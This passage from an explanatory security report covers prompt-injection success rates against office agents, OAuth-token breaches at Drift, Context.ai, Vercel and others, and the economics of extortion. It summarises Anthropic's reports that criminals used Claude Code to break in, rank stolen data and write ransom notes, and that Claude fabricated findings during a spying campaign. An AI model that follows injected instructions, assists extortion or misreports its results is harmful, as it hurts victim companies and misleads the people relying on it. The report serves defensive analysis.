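| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The formula slightly overestimates the risk here too, though rounding could explain the difference for Fable 5.1. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and most of the others failed 24% to 53% of the time.

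Fable 5.1 did very well, and no attack succeeded within 15 attempts in the scenarios where it worked through tools, which are the closest to office work. But Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better against it. Someone who studied Fable 5.1 could probably do better than this fixed set of attacks. Results also depend heavily on which attacks are used. The Decoder reported a 2.0% rate for Opus 5, but the rate was 4.8% in the newer version of the test, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The later Fable 5.2 also did far worse in PromptArmor's long business tasks than Fable 5.1 did here.

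An attacker can also spread attempts across companies instead of repeating them against one. At a success rate of 1%, an email sent to 1,000 companies would compromise ten of them on average. If the companies all use the same agent, though, a few emails are likely to work at almost all of them and the rest at almost none. Dziemian and colleagues saw something like this in the contest, where 63 nearly identical attacks from one contestant worked across nine models and 21 scenarios.

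Failed attempts give the company a chance to notice the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the company blocks the sender after ten, the chance of a leak is about 10%, compared with 63% after a hundred. With a zero-click attack, however, the employee may never open the email, and an agent that ignores the hidden instructions may not report them, so the company has to look for these attempts itself.

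## Two breaches through AI vendors with access to company accounts

An AI vendor often has standing access to its customers' accounts. A thief who breaks into the vendor can use that access to copy the customers' records without planting any text for a model to read. In August 2025, thieves did this to customers of Salesloft, the company behind the AI sales agent Drift. In early 2026, a break-in at Context.ai, which made an AI office suite, led to the Vercel breach mentioned earlier.

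### What an OAuth grant permits

When an employee connects an AI tool to a work account, the account's provider, such as Google, lists the permissions the tool is asking for. These may be narrow, such as only seeing the employee's calendar, or broad enough to let the tool read all her mail, send mail from her account, and open or change every file she has access to.

If she agrees, the provider issues an access token, which usually expires within hours. Many providers also issue a refresh token, which the vendor can keep exchanging for new access tokens, often for months, without asking the employee again. The vendor has to store the refresh token because its agent may need to work while the employee is away.

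The provider checks the employee's password, and usually a second factor such as a code from her phone, only when she approves the connection, so someone who steals the resulting token needs neither. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that OAuth tokens keep working after a password change, and that companies rarely review an app's access after approving it.

Theft through a token is also hard to notice. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warns that a malicious app can look like a trusted one in Salesforce's records because Salesforce issued the malicious app's token. A thief who uses a trusted app's token is even harder to tell apart from the real vendor.

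### How the Drift theft worked

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors and pass promising ones to sales staff through Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift therefore needed tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts.

The thieves used those tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, according to the Google advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They first counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce system, then exported records in bulk. The user records included names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers.

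A program automated the export for each company. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* said that one token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of every organisation connected to Drift.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the Google-owned firm Mandiant investigated and found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either system or why the customers' tokens were in the AWS environment. Mandiant wrote in its final summary that the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens, but did not explain how the intruder obtained them.

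Estimates of how many organisations were affected vary widely. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that the theft affected them. The true number is probably between 22 and Google's figure, because Google counted organisations that may have lost data, and many companies don't announce a loss unless they have to.

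Companies also lost different kinds of data. On 26 August, Google's advisory repeated Salesloft's view that only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. Two days later, Google reported that the thieves had used tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic (2025) had received no notice that the theft affected it, but checked anyway. It found its Salesforce records untouched and one employee's mailbox exposed through Drift Email.

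### Why Google thought the thieves wanted credentials

Customers and support staff sometimes type passwords and access keys into support cases. After exporting the data, the thieves searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store large databases. Larsen and colleagues therefore judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials.

One such key could give a thief access to far more than the Salesforce record that contained it. It could also belong to a company that had never used Drift but had once sent the key to a supplier's support desk.

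The searches show that the thieves wanted credentials, but they are weaker evidence that credentials were the main aim. The thieves could also sell the customer records they copied from hundreds of companies, or threaten to publish them. CyberScoop reported that Google had not yet determined the group's motives, and that Mandiant, in its investigations, had not yet seen anyone use the stolen credentials.

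### What revoking the tokens achieved

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. Google said the attacks stopped after that. The last theft Google dated was on 18 August, so the thieves may already have finished with many of their targets.

Salesloft invalidated all the affected tokens at once by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift with API keys they managed themselves, so it told them to revoke those keys. Revoking tokens and keys did not protect the records already copied or any passwords in them, so each company had to search its Salesforce data for credentials and replace them one by one.

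Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Salesforce had disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution. It restored that connection in early September but kept Drift disabled, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2025).

Limiting Drift's token to Drift's own internet addresses could have prevented much of the theft from customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses, and that they should treat any other successful connection as suspect. The thieves connected through rented servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so their copy of the token would not have worked from there. The FBI recommends restrictions of this kind, although they don't help when an intruder can send requests from the vendor's own servers.

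### The extortion that followed

Accounts of the Drift theft often confuse it with a separate series of thefts from Salesforce customers. Since October 2024, a group that the FBI calls UNC6040 had been phoning companies and posing as their IT support. The callers persuaded staff to hand over login details or approve a malicious app, often an altered version of Salesforce's data-export program. The FBI uses a different name, UNC6395, for the Drift thieves. In its September 2025 alert, the FBI said that some victims of the phone calls had received extortion emails, but it did not mention any sent to Drift's customers.

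In early October, a group calling itself Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters opened a website to extort Salesforce customers. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the site listed companies that had lost data through the phone calls, including Toyota and FedEx. The group offered to drop its demands against all of them if Salesforce paid, and set a deadline of 10 October. Salesforce refused. After the deadline, according to Unit 42 (2025), news reports indicated that the group had leaked data allegedly belonging to six companies. Those leaks followed demands about data stolen through the phone calls, so they are not good evidence of extortion over Drift.

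Help Net Security's *Hackers launch data leak site to extort 39 victims, or Salesforce* (2025) reported that the group had announced it would start extorting Drift's customers by the end of that week.

In November, Salesforce found unusual activity in apps made by Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) noted that Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift theft. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach*, the ShinyHunters group said it had used secrets from that theft to reach another 285 Salesforce systems. It also said its next leak site would cover both campaigns and almost 1,000 organisations.

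If this is true, someone used the credentials stolen through Drift to break into another vendor, which supports Google's view of the motive. The group's total is also plausible, since 700 and 285 add up to 985. But the group could have taken the 700 from press reports, and extortionists benefit from appearing to have more data than they have. In August, Austin Larsen of Google had told The Hacker News (2025) that he had seen no compelling evidence connecting the Drift thieves to other groups.

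The evidence of extortion over Drift is therefore a threat in October and a promised leak site in November, neither of which shows that any Drift customer paid. FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, warned in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that such data could also be used to target the customers whose details it contains.

### From an AI office suite to Vercel's customers

The breach at Vercel began with an AI product that the hosting company had never bought.

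Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025 as a self-service product for consumers. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

The attacker may have got into Context.ai through an employee's infected computer. The security firm Hudson Rock found that malware had stolen login details from the machine in February 2026. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* dates the infection to 17 February and reports that the employee had been searching for ways to cheat in the game Roblox. According to The Stack, Hudson Rock linked the infection to the breach because it had no record of any other Context.ai compromise in the period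 before the breach.

That inference is reasonable but unproven. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin as a source, but Context.ai's statement doesn't mention an infected computer. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) describes the link as unconfirmed.

In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer and shut down the office suite. It realised only when Vercel contacted it in April that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

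The attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems (Vercel, 2026). Vercel has not explained exactly how the attacker made each move. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker may have used single sign-on, which lets someone log in to several services with one account, or found passwords in the employee's mail and files.

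Inside Vercel, the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings a program needs when it runs. They often include database passwords and payment service keys. Trend Micro says a project commonly has 10 to 30 of these variables, so a customer with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500. Vercel said the attacker reached only a limited subset of customers, but a single database password can be enough to steal a company's client list.

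Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April 2026. One customer said OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a sign that at least one secret was already circulating, not as proof that Vercel knew about the breach. A wider search of Vercel's logs later that month found a few more victims, along with other compromised accounts that Vercel considers unrelated. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October without stating in its bulletin how many customers the attacker had reached.

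Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, citing their speed and knowledge of the company's systems. Ordinary scripts can also work quickly, as the Drift thieves showed, and Vercel has not published evidence showing whether AI helped the attackers.

### What encryption protected

Vercel let customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read its value after it was saved. In an early statement, Vercel said it had no evidence that the attacker had accessed any sensitive variables. Its final bulletin still describes the exposed variables as non-sensitive, so this protection seems to have worked.

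The other variables had weaker protection, but Vercel had probably encrypted them too. Trend Micro says they were not encrypted in storage. However, its article also reports that Rauch said Vercel encrypts all of them, and Vercel said in its bulletin that the attacker decrypted them. Encryption in storage protects data if someone steals a disk or a raw copy of the database, but not if they can use a system that decrypts the values on request, as this attacker could.

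The "sensitive" setting was off by default, so developers had to remember to turn it on for every secret. Trend Micro reasonably criticises this choice, because people often leave defaults unchanged. Vercel now lists "stronger defaults" among its improvements.

Switching the setting on afterwards could not protect a value the attacker had already read, so customers had to replace each exposed secret at the service that issued it. They also had to redeploy their applications, because older deployments kept using the old values. Deleting the Vercel project was not enough, because a stolen database password would still open the database.

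The setting also might not stop an attacker who could alter the application from reading sensitive secrets, because a running application has to receive them in usable form. This attack did not test that limit. Vercel advised customers to look for deployments they did not recognise.

### The $2 million price and the disputed seller

The Stack, citing outlets that had seen the post, reported that a seller on the criminal marketplace BreachForums offered data from Vercel for $2 million. The Record describes the same sum as a ransom demand, and Trend Micro mentions a reported demand over the messaging service Telegram. The seller may have tried to get the money from both Vercel and other criminals, but none of these reports describes a payment.

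The seller claimed to have source code, access keys and about 580 employee records. Vercel's bulletin doesn't confirm that any of this was taken, beyond the environment variables, which can contain keys. Trend Micro suggests that the seller may have exaggerated, or that the data may be from another incident or may not exist.

The seller used the name ShinyHunters, but people linked to recent attacks under that name denied involvement to the news site BleepingComputer. A denial from criminals is weak evidence, but anyone can use the name, and a seller might use a famous one to make the offer more credible. Wiz also raises the possibility of a copycat. It is therefore unclear who was selling the data or whether that person carried out the breach.

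### Who was responsible

Vercel and Context.ai agree that a stolen token opened the employee's Google account, but they emphasise different failures. Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai and says the compromise of Context.ai's app may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Context.ai stresses that Vercel was not its customer, and that Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant broad permissions. The two accounts are compatible, but each company leaves out the part that reflects worst on it. Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss those settings, and Context.ai doesn't explain how the intruder got into its systems.

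The employee made a mistake by giving an unvetted consumer product full access to a work account. But approving an app takes only a few clicks. A company that lets any employee do it is relying on all of them to be careful, and among hundreds of employees, someone will eventually approve an app they shouldn't.

Vercel's administrators could have prevented it more reliably. Google Workspace lets administrators control which outside apps employees can connect. If Vercel had required approval for new apps, the employee's request would have gone to someone whose job was to assess it, and who could easily have refused full access to a small vendor's consumer product. Trend Micro recommends treating each grant of access as a vendor relationship that the company reviews before approval and periodically afterward. This slows employees down somewhat and limits their freedom to experiment, but administrators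 can reduce the delay by approving common tools in advance.

An approved list would have done little to prevent the Drift theft, because companies had generally chosen to connect Drift. They could instead have limited what it could read. A website chat agent needs to record sales leads, but it probably doesn't need to export thousands of support cases. Removing that permission would have kept the thieves from taking those cases and any passwords in them.

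The vendors are mostly responsible for losing the tokens. They had to store them in some form, but Salesloft stored its customers' tokens in a way that let one intrusion expose them all. The researcher Florian Roth criticized the Context.ai breach on similar grounds, blaming "too much access, weak separation" and poor monitoring as well as the malware.

Context.ai could also have revoked every user's token as soon as it found the intruder in March, without waiting for proof of theft. This might not have prevented the Vercel breach, because Trend Micro dates the takeover of the employee's account to March too, and neither company has published dates exact enough to show whether the takeover came first. But users only have to reconnect an app after an unnecessary revocation, and a stolen token left active can expose everything in their accounts.

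Salesforce said that the Drift theft did not involve a flaw in its core platform. That appears to be correct, since its software carried out requests made with a valid token, but a platform can still watch for a familiar app suddenly exporting far more data than usual. Customers of Vercel, which is also a platform, had even less control over the outcome, because they had no dealings with Context.ai and no way to vet it, and Vercel had chosen the default that left many of their secrets readable.

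### Similar breaches since April 2026

The closest repeat of the Drift theft happened at Klue, which sells software for tracking competitors. Klue held the same kind of access, though it is not mainly an AI agent vendor. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), on 11 June an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connected Klue to its customers' accounts. The code collected OAuth tokens for Salesforce and other platforms. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue replaced the credentials that morning.

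That was much faster than the response to the Drift theft, but still too slow for many customers. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) lists more than a dozen organisations that confirmed they were affected, including the password manager LastPass. The thieves used automated scripts to copy contact details, support cases and business reports. A program can export a company's customer records in well under a day, so revoking tokens works best alongside limits on how much data each token can access.

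The extortion was also much clearer than after the Drift breach. A group called Icarus claimed the theft on 19 June and emailed demands to affected companies. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, reported that the group gave them until 22 June to respond before it would release their data.

Hackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, in two separate incidents in October. They took billing information, account secrets and datasets (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In *Fireworks AI Breach*, the security engineer David (2026) traced the consequences for three customers. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Notion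 said the exposed data included transcripts of conversations with its AI, which can contain anything an employee has asked an office agent about.

Cursor's case resembled the Drift theft more closely. A key that Cursor had given Fireworks provided access to stored records of the work of Cursor's coding agents. Some of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and these led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. As with the passwords in Salesforce support cases, one theft led to another because secrets had been left in ordinary business records.

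Other thieves have taken keys that give access to AI models. Braintrust, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, discovered an intruder in one of its AWS accounts on 4 May, according to *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026). The company had stored customers' keys for AI providers. SecurityWeek reported that the breach affected at least one customer and that three others noticed suspicious jumps in usage. In October, a breach at the coding tool OpenCode may have exposed such keys for 1.4% of its users, according to *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026).

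*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running models at the victim's expense. The victim's main loss is money, but a stolen token can also expose company records if the AI provider stores files or past conversations that the token can open.

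## How stolen company records are used for extortion and espionage

Extortionists have to tell a company about a theft because they want to be paid for keeping its records private, while spies need to hide it so that the company carries on with the plans they have read and leaves their access in place. He et al. named extortion and espionage as likely uses of the client list in their imagined office.

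### What each kind of record is worth

An extortionist can use a company's financial statements to set a demand it can afford, which is more likely to be paid than one that would bankrupt it. The same files often include salary figures, which the thief could publish to embarrass the company. A competitor could learn the company's profit margins and debts from the statements, and anyone who reads its results before publication could trade on them illegally.

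A thief can use stolen customer data to put pressure on a company, because the company may have to notify its customers and answer to a regulator, and some customers will leave. The thief can also sell the data, demand money from individual customers, or pose as the company in a message about a real invoice. A rival would more likely use the data to see who buys what, and at what price.

Contracts contain prices and terms that the company agreed to keep confidential. An extortionist can threaten to show one customer the discount that another receives. Spies may want the technical specifications attached to a contract, or may use its terms to predict what the company will accept in its next negotiation.

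Stolen passwords and access keys are useful only until the company replaces them. A thief who finds one in a stolen mailbox therefore has the same reason as a spy to avoid detection, even if they plan extortion later. The Drift thieves searched for such keys in August 2025, and the threats to extort Drift's customers did not appear until October.

### How a company finds out

A company that receives an extortion demand at least learns that somebody may have its files, and thieves often offer a file list or a few samples as proof. But the demand comes after the data has gone, and thieves can exaggerate, as the seller of Vercel's data may have done, so the company still has to work out from its own records what was taken and how.

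Spies, unlike extortionists, don't reveal a theft by demanding payment. Unless an outsider notices first, as Koi did with postmark-mcp, a company can detect the spying only through traces such as an agent's tool calls, the log of sent mail or an unfamiliar sign-in with a vendor's token.

A company that has received no demand therefore has some evidence against extortion but almost none against espionage.

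### What a model found in Enron's email

Someone who steals a mail archive still has to find the valuable parts. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether language models could read the emails and find those parts. Like Zeng and colleagues, they used the Enron emails, sent and received by 150 employees.

They first looked for passwords, credit card numbers and US social security numbers, and compared the models with Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a conventional program that companies use to find confidential data. In a search for passwords, for example, precision is the share of flagged items that really are passwords, and recall is the share of the real passwords that the search finds.

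The conventional program found slightly more than 300 passwords with a precision just below 70%, while a language model found more than 600 with a precision above 95%. If those totals count only real passwords, a thief would have to check about 430 items to get 300 passwords with the conventional program, and about 630 to get 600 with the model. Carlini and colleagues give recall as the number of passwords found, so their result doesn't show how many the model missed.

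The conventional search cost $1.50 and the model's search cost roughly $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the model was the better choice for a thief if a password was worth more than 40 cents, or a credit card number more than $4.48. They assumed that a person could weed out false alarms at no cost, which favours the conventional search because it produced more of them.

The numbers would be different for a modern company, because people emailed passwords far more often in Enron's day. The model's advantage over conventional software should carry over better, and it was larger for material that conventional software handles badly. Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the documents, half of which contained passwords, into other languages. The conventional program found only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions, less than a tenth of its English total.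 The model's results varied by about 6% between languages.

The result was similar for scanned paper. In government files on the Kennedy assassination, a model identified 767 possible social security numbers, of which 708 (92.3%) were correct. Standard text-recognition software followed by the conventional search found 142. Another model went through 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings, about 23 hours of audio, for at most $15. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company.

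Much of what a person would pay to hide has no recognisable format, unlike a password or card number, so Carlini and colleagues grouped the emails by employee, gave each person's mail to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. The model combined hints from many messages and correctly concluded that one employee was having an affair with a colleague.

This result is striking, but it is only one result. Carlini and colleagues report no precision or recall for this kind of search, so it is unclear how many secrets the model missed or how many innocent friendships it would have misread. The Enron emails have also been public for more than twenty years, so Claude may have seen them in training, an advantage it would not have with a newly stolen mailbox.

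### Why cheap reading changes who is worth threatening

Carlini and colleagues describe a criminal's return with a simple formula:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack

To cover that fixed cost, most criminals have attacked many victims in the same way. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, works on almost anyone because almost everyone wants their files back. A threat based on what the files contain could bring in more money, but somebody had to read them, and only a rich target justified that expense. Carlini and colleagues argue that with language models, criminals no longer have to choose between attacking many victims and attacking each one in depth.

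An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a thief has a small company's mail and thinks that a threat based on its contents has a 2% chance of producing a $50,000 payment. The threat is worth

0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

If reading the mail takes $2,000 of a person's time, the thief loses $1,000 on average and is better off leaving the company alone. If a model can read it for $20, the thief gains $980 on average. The table shows the average result for other invented probabilities of payment.

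| Chance of a $50,000 payment | Average payment | After $2,000 of human reading | After $20 of model use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $50 | −$1,950 | $30 |
| 1% | $500 | −$1,500 | $480 |
| 2% | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $980 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $3,000 | $4,980 |

A thief who has people read the stolen records breaks even if the chance of payment is 4%, but with a model doing the reading, the break-even chance is 0.04%. A thief with a model can therefore break even threatening companies that are a hundred times less likely to pay.

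The example counts only the cost of reading. The thief also has to break in, negotiate and launder the money, and if those steps cost more than $1,000 per victim, a model makes no difference to the decision. The example should also count only the extra money that a tailored threat brings in. If a generic threat to publish everything already had a 1% chance of success, reading the mail would add only $500 to the average payment, which is still far more than the $20 it costs.

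A cost of $20 per employee is close to what Carlini and colleagues found. Processing the whole archive with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost several thousand dollars, or $20 for each of the 150 employees if the total were $3,000. They considered some of their attacks still too expensive to use widely but expected prices to fall. GPT-4o mini already identified passwords better than the original GPT-4 had at launch, at less than a hundredth of the price.

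Models also make mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues think this would matter little to criminals. If 10% of attempts fail because the model hallucinated, the thief loses about 10% of the value. The loss may be larger for blackmail, since a victim who receives a threat based on a model's mistake would conclude that the thief has nothing.

### A criminal who used Claude to set ransom demands

Three months after that paper, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used a model much as the paper had predicted. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an operation that potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

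Claude helped with the break-ins and copied the data. It then sorted thousands of records, including bank details, patient information and social security numbers, by how the criminal could make money from them. It analysed each victim's finances to work out how much to demand. It also wrote ransom notes containing the victim's financial figures and number of employees, with threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also says some exceeded $500,000. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to respond.

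Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways to exploit each victim. Anthropic published a simulated plan for an organisation funded partly by donations. In it, the criminal could demand payment from the organisation to keep its salaries and donor records private. If it refused, the criminal could sell the donors' details or demand money from the biggest donors one at a time. In a simulated ransom note to a defence supplier, the criminal threatened to send its contracts and personnel files to regulators, competitors and newspapers.

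These documents are Anthropic's illustrations, so their details are weaker evidence than the company's description of what Claude did. Anthropic could see how the criminal used Claude but doesn't report how many victims paid. The criminal evidently found it worthwhile to have a model read stolen files and tailor the threats, but the case doesn't show whether tailored threats earn more than generic ones.

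The criminal did not get in through an office agent, but an agent's leak could supply the same kinds of files, and the rest of the operation would work the same way. The criminal left the victims' files unencrypted and relied entirely on the threat of publication. Carlini and colleagues had warned that defences that watch for mass encryption would be little use against such thefts. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, thieves took data in 94% of extortion incidents in 2025.

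### How often victims pay

Most companies refuse to pay when thieves have only copied their data. Coveware, a Veeam subsidiary that advises extortion victims, found that 15% of its clients in that position paid in the second quarter of 2026, which Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) calls a historic low. The rate was 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*.

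The rate rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, but Coveware regards the change as normal variation. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents that quarter ended without payment, a figure that probably includes cases with encrypted files. Similarly, just under 21% of the security company GuidePoint's clients paid that quarter, down from 50% a year earlier, according to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026). The 21% represents only about six of 29 cases, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 38%.

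Companies pay much more often when they can't use their files. Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to its four-year average. Its sample differs from Coveware's, so encryption may not explain the whole difference. But a company that pays for a decryption key can test whether it works, which it can't do with a promise of silence.

Thieves have broken promises to delete stolen data. When police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they found data that the group had told victims it would delete. After the Klue breach in June 2026, somebody reportedly paid to have the stolen customer records deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to still have the victims' names and samples of the data. Several victims that had paid to keep their breaches secret were later identified through leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group. Payment also rarely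 removes a legal duty to report a breach.

Repeated thefts weaken the threat further. Coveware says that thieves who attack software vendors often take the same company's customer data more than once in a year, so paying one group does little good. The extortion group CL0P pioneered mass thefts in which thieves exploit one widely used product and send demands to every company that used it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of victims paid in CL0P's 2021 campaign, and argues that these campaigns now earn less.

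The payments that do happen are large. Across all of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, the median payment was $400,000 and the average $1,025,278. GuidePoint's average was $321,000. In the previous quarter, Coveware's median was $150,000, but a few very large payments raised the average to $1,880,612. Many of these came from law firms. The Silent Ransom Group had tricked staff into giving it access, then threatened to publish confidential records belonging to the firms' clients. The contents of stolen files can evidently have a large effect on how much victims pay, as Carlini and colleagues assumed, although this group relied on phone calls and even visits to victims' offices to get them.

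A 15% chance of a $150,000 payment is worth $22,500, enough to pay for plenty of human reading. This estimate is rough, because Coveware's clients are not typical victims and its median payment includes payments for encrypted files. Still, even before language models existed, criminals who attacked medium-sized and large companies could probably afford to read the best of what they stole. By making reading cheaper, models probably make more difference to small companies and to individual customers named in the files, whom few criminals would have studied one by one.

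### A spying campaign that used Claude

Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

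The spies used Claude Code to explore the targets' systems, break in and collect data. At one technology company, they had Claude search databases on its own, pick out proprietary information and rank it by intelligence value. In an example of a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours, and then a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Anthropic also found signs that the spies later handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

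Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the spies had to check its results. Such errors are probably more harmful in espionage than in extortion, because a government that believes an invented report may act on it, while an extortionist whose threat fails can try another victim.

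Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account. The company doesn't name the victims, publish technical traces that other companies could search for, or explain how it linked the group to China. It inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but gives no calculation. That share is also a poor measure of how independently Claude acted, because people chose the targets, authorised the break-ins and decided which data to keep. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how readers see its model's abilities, and it ends the account by recommending AI for defence. However, it also admits, against that interest, that Claude fabricated results.

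Anthropic found the campaign in its records of Claude's use and notified the affected organisations. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them had already noticed the theft. Spies who ran an open model on their own computers would leave no such records with an AI company, so it couldn't warn their victims.

The spies in this campaign broke in from outside with their own agent and did not start with a leak from an office agent. None of the thefts and flaws described earlier is a confirmed case of espionage through an office agent, although attacks as hard to notice as EchoLeak and ReLeak would have suited a spy.

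### Official warnings in late 2026

Government agencies now report AI-assisted break-ins as a regular problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to change attackers' speed and reach more than their goals. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), calls an increase in attackers' speed, scale and efficiency "highly likely".

On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He expected attackers to find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale rather than use new methods. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws.

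Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's view that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It was describing familiar attacks that have become cheaper to run, which fits Carlini and colleagues' argument better than Anthropic's description of its espionage case as a "fundamental shift".

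The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which says that attackers have run AI-assisted campaigns worldwide since at least October, automating stages from initially surveying a target to removing its data. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has ordered agencies to use for AI.) The FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they targeted, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Neither the FBI nor the NCSC gave a count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear.

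Most of the FBI's warning concerns attackers who use AI to break in, but one passage covers indirect prompt injection of office agents through emails, supplier invoices and customer tickets. It describes no actual case. The FBI wants a person to approve any payment, change to records or change to system settings before an agent makes it. Those approvals could prevent fraud and sabotage, but they would not stop an agent from stealing a client list by reading it and sending it out in a web request, because neither step would need approval.

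## Agent designs and company controls that block a leak

Training makes an agent less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but it doesn't limit the damage when the agent does follow them. Some newer designs assume that a model will sometimes be fooled, and restrict what it can do when that happens. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Microsoft's FIDES, from the same year, applies similar ideas more flexibly. Both use information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks actions that would send it anywhere in violation of its labels.

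### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL extends Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models. A planner can use tools but receives only the user's request. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages but has no tools, so it can't act on instructions planted in them.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in his design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner chooses the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the agent sends the document to the wrong person.

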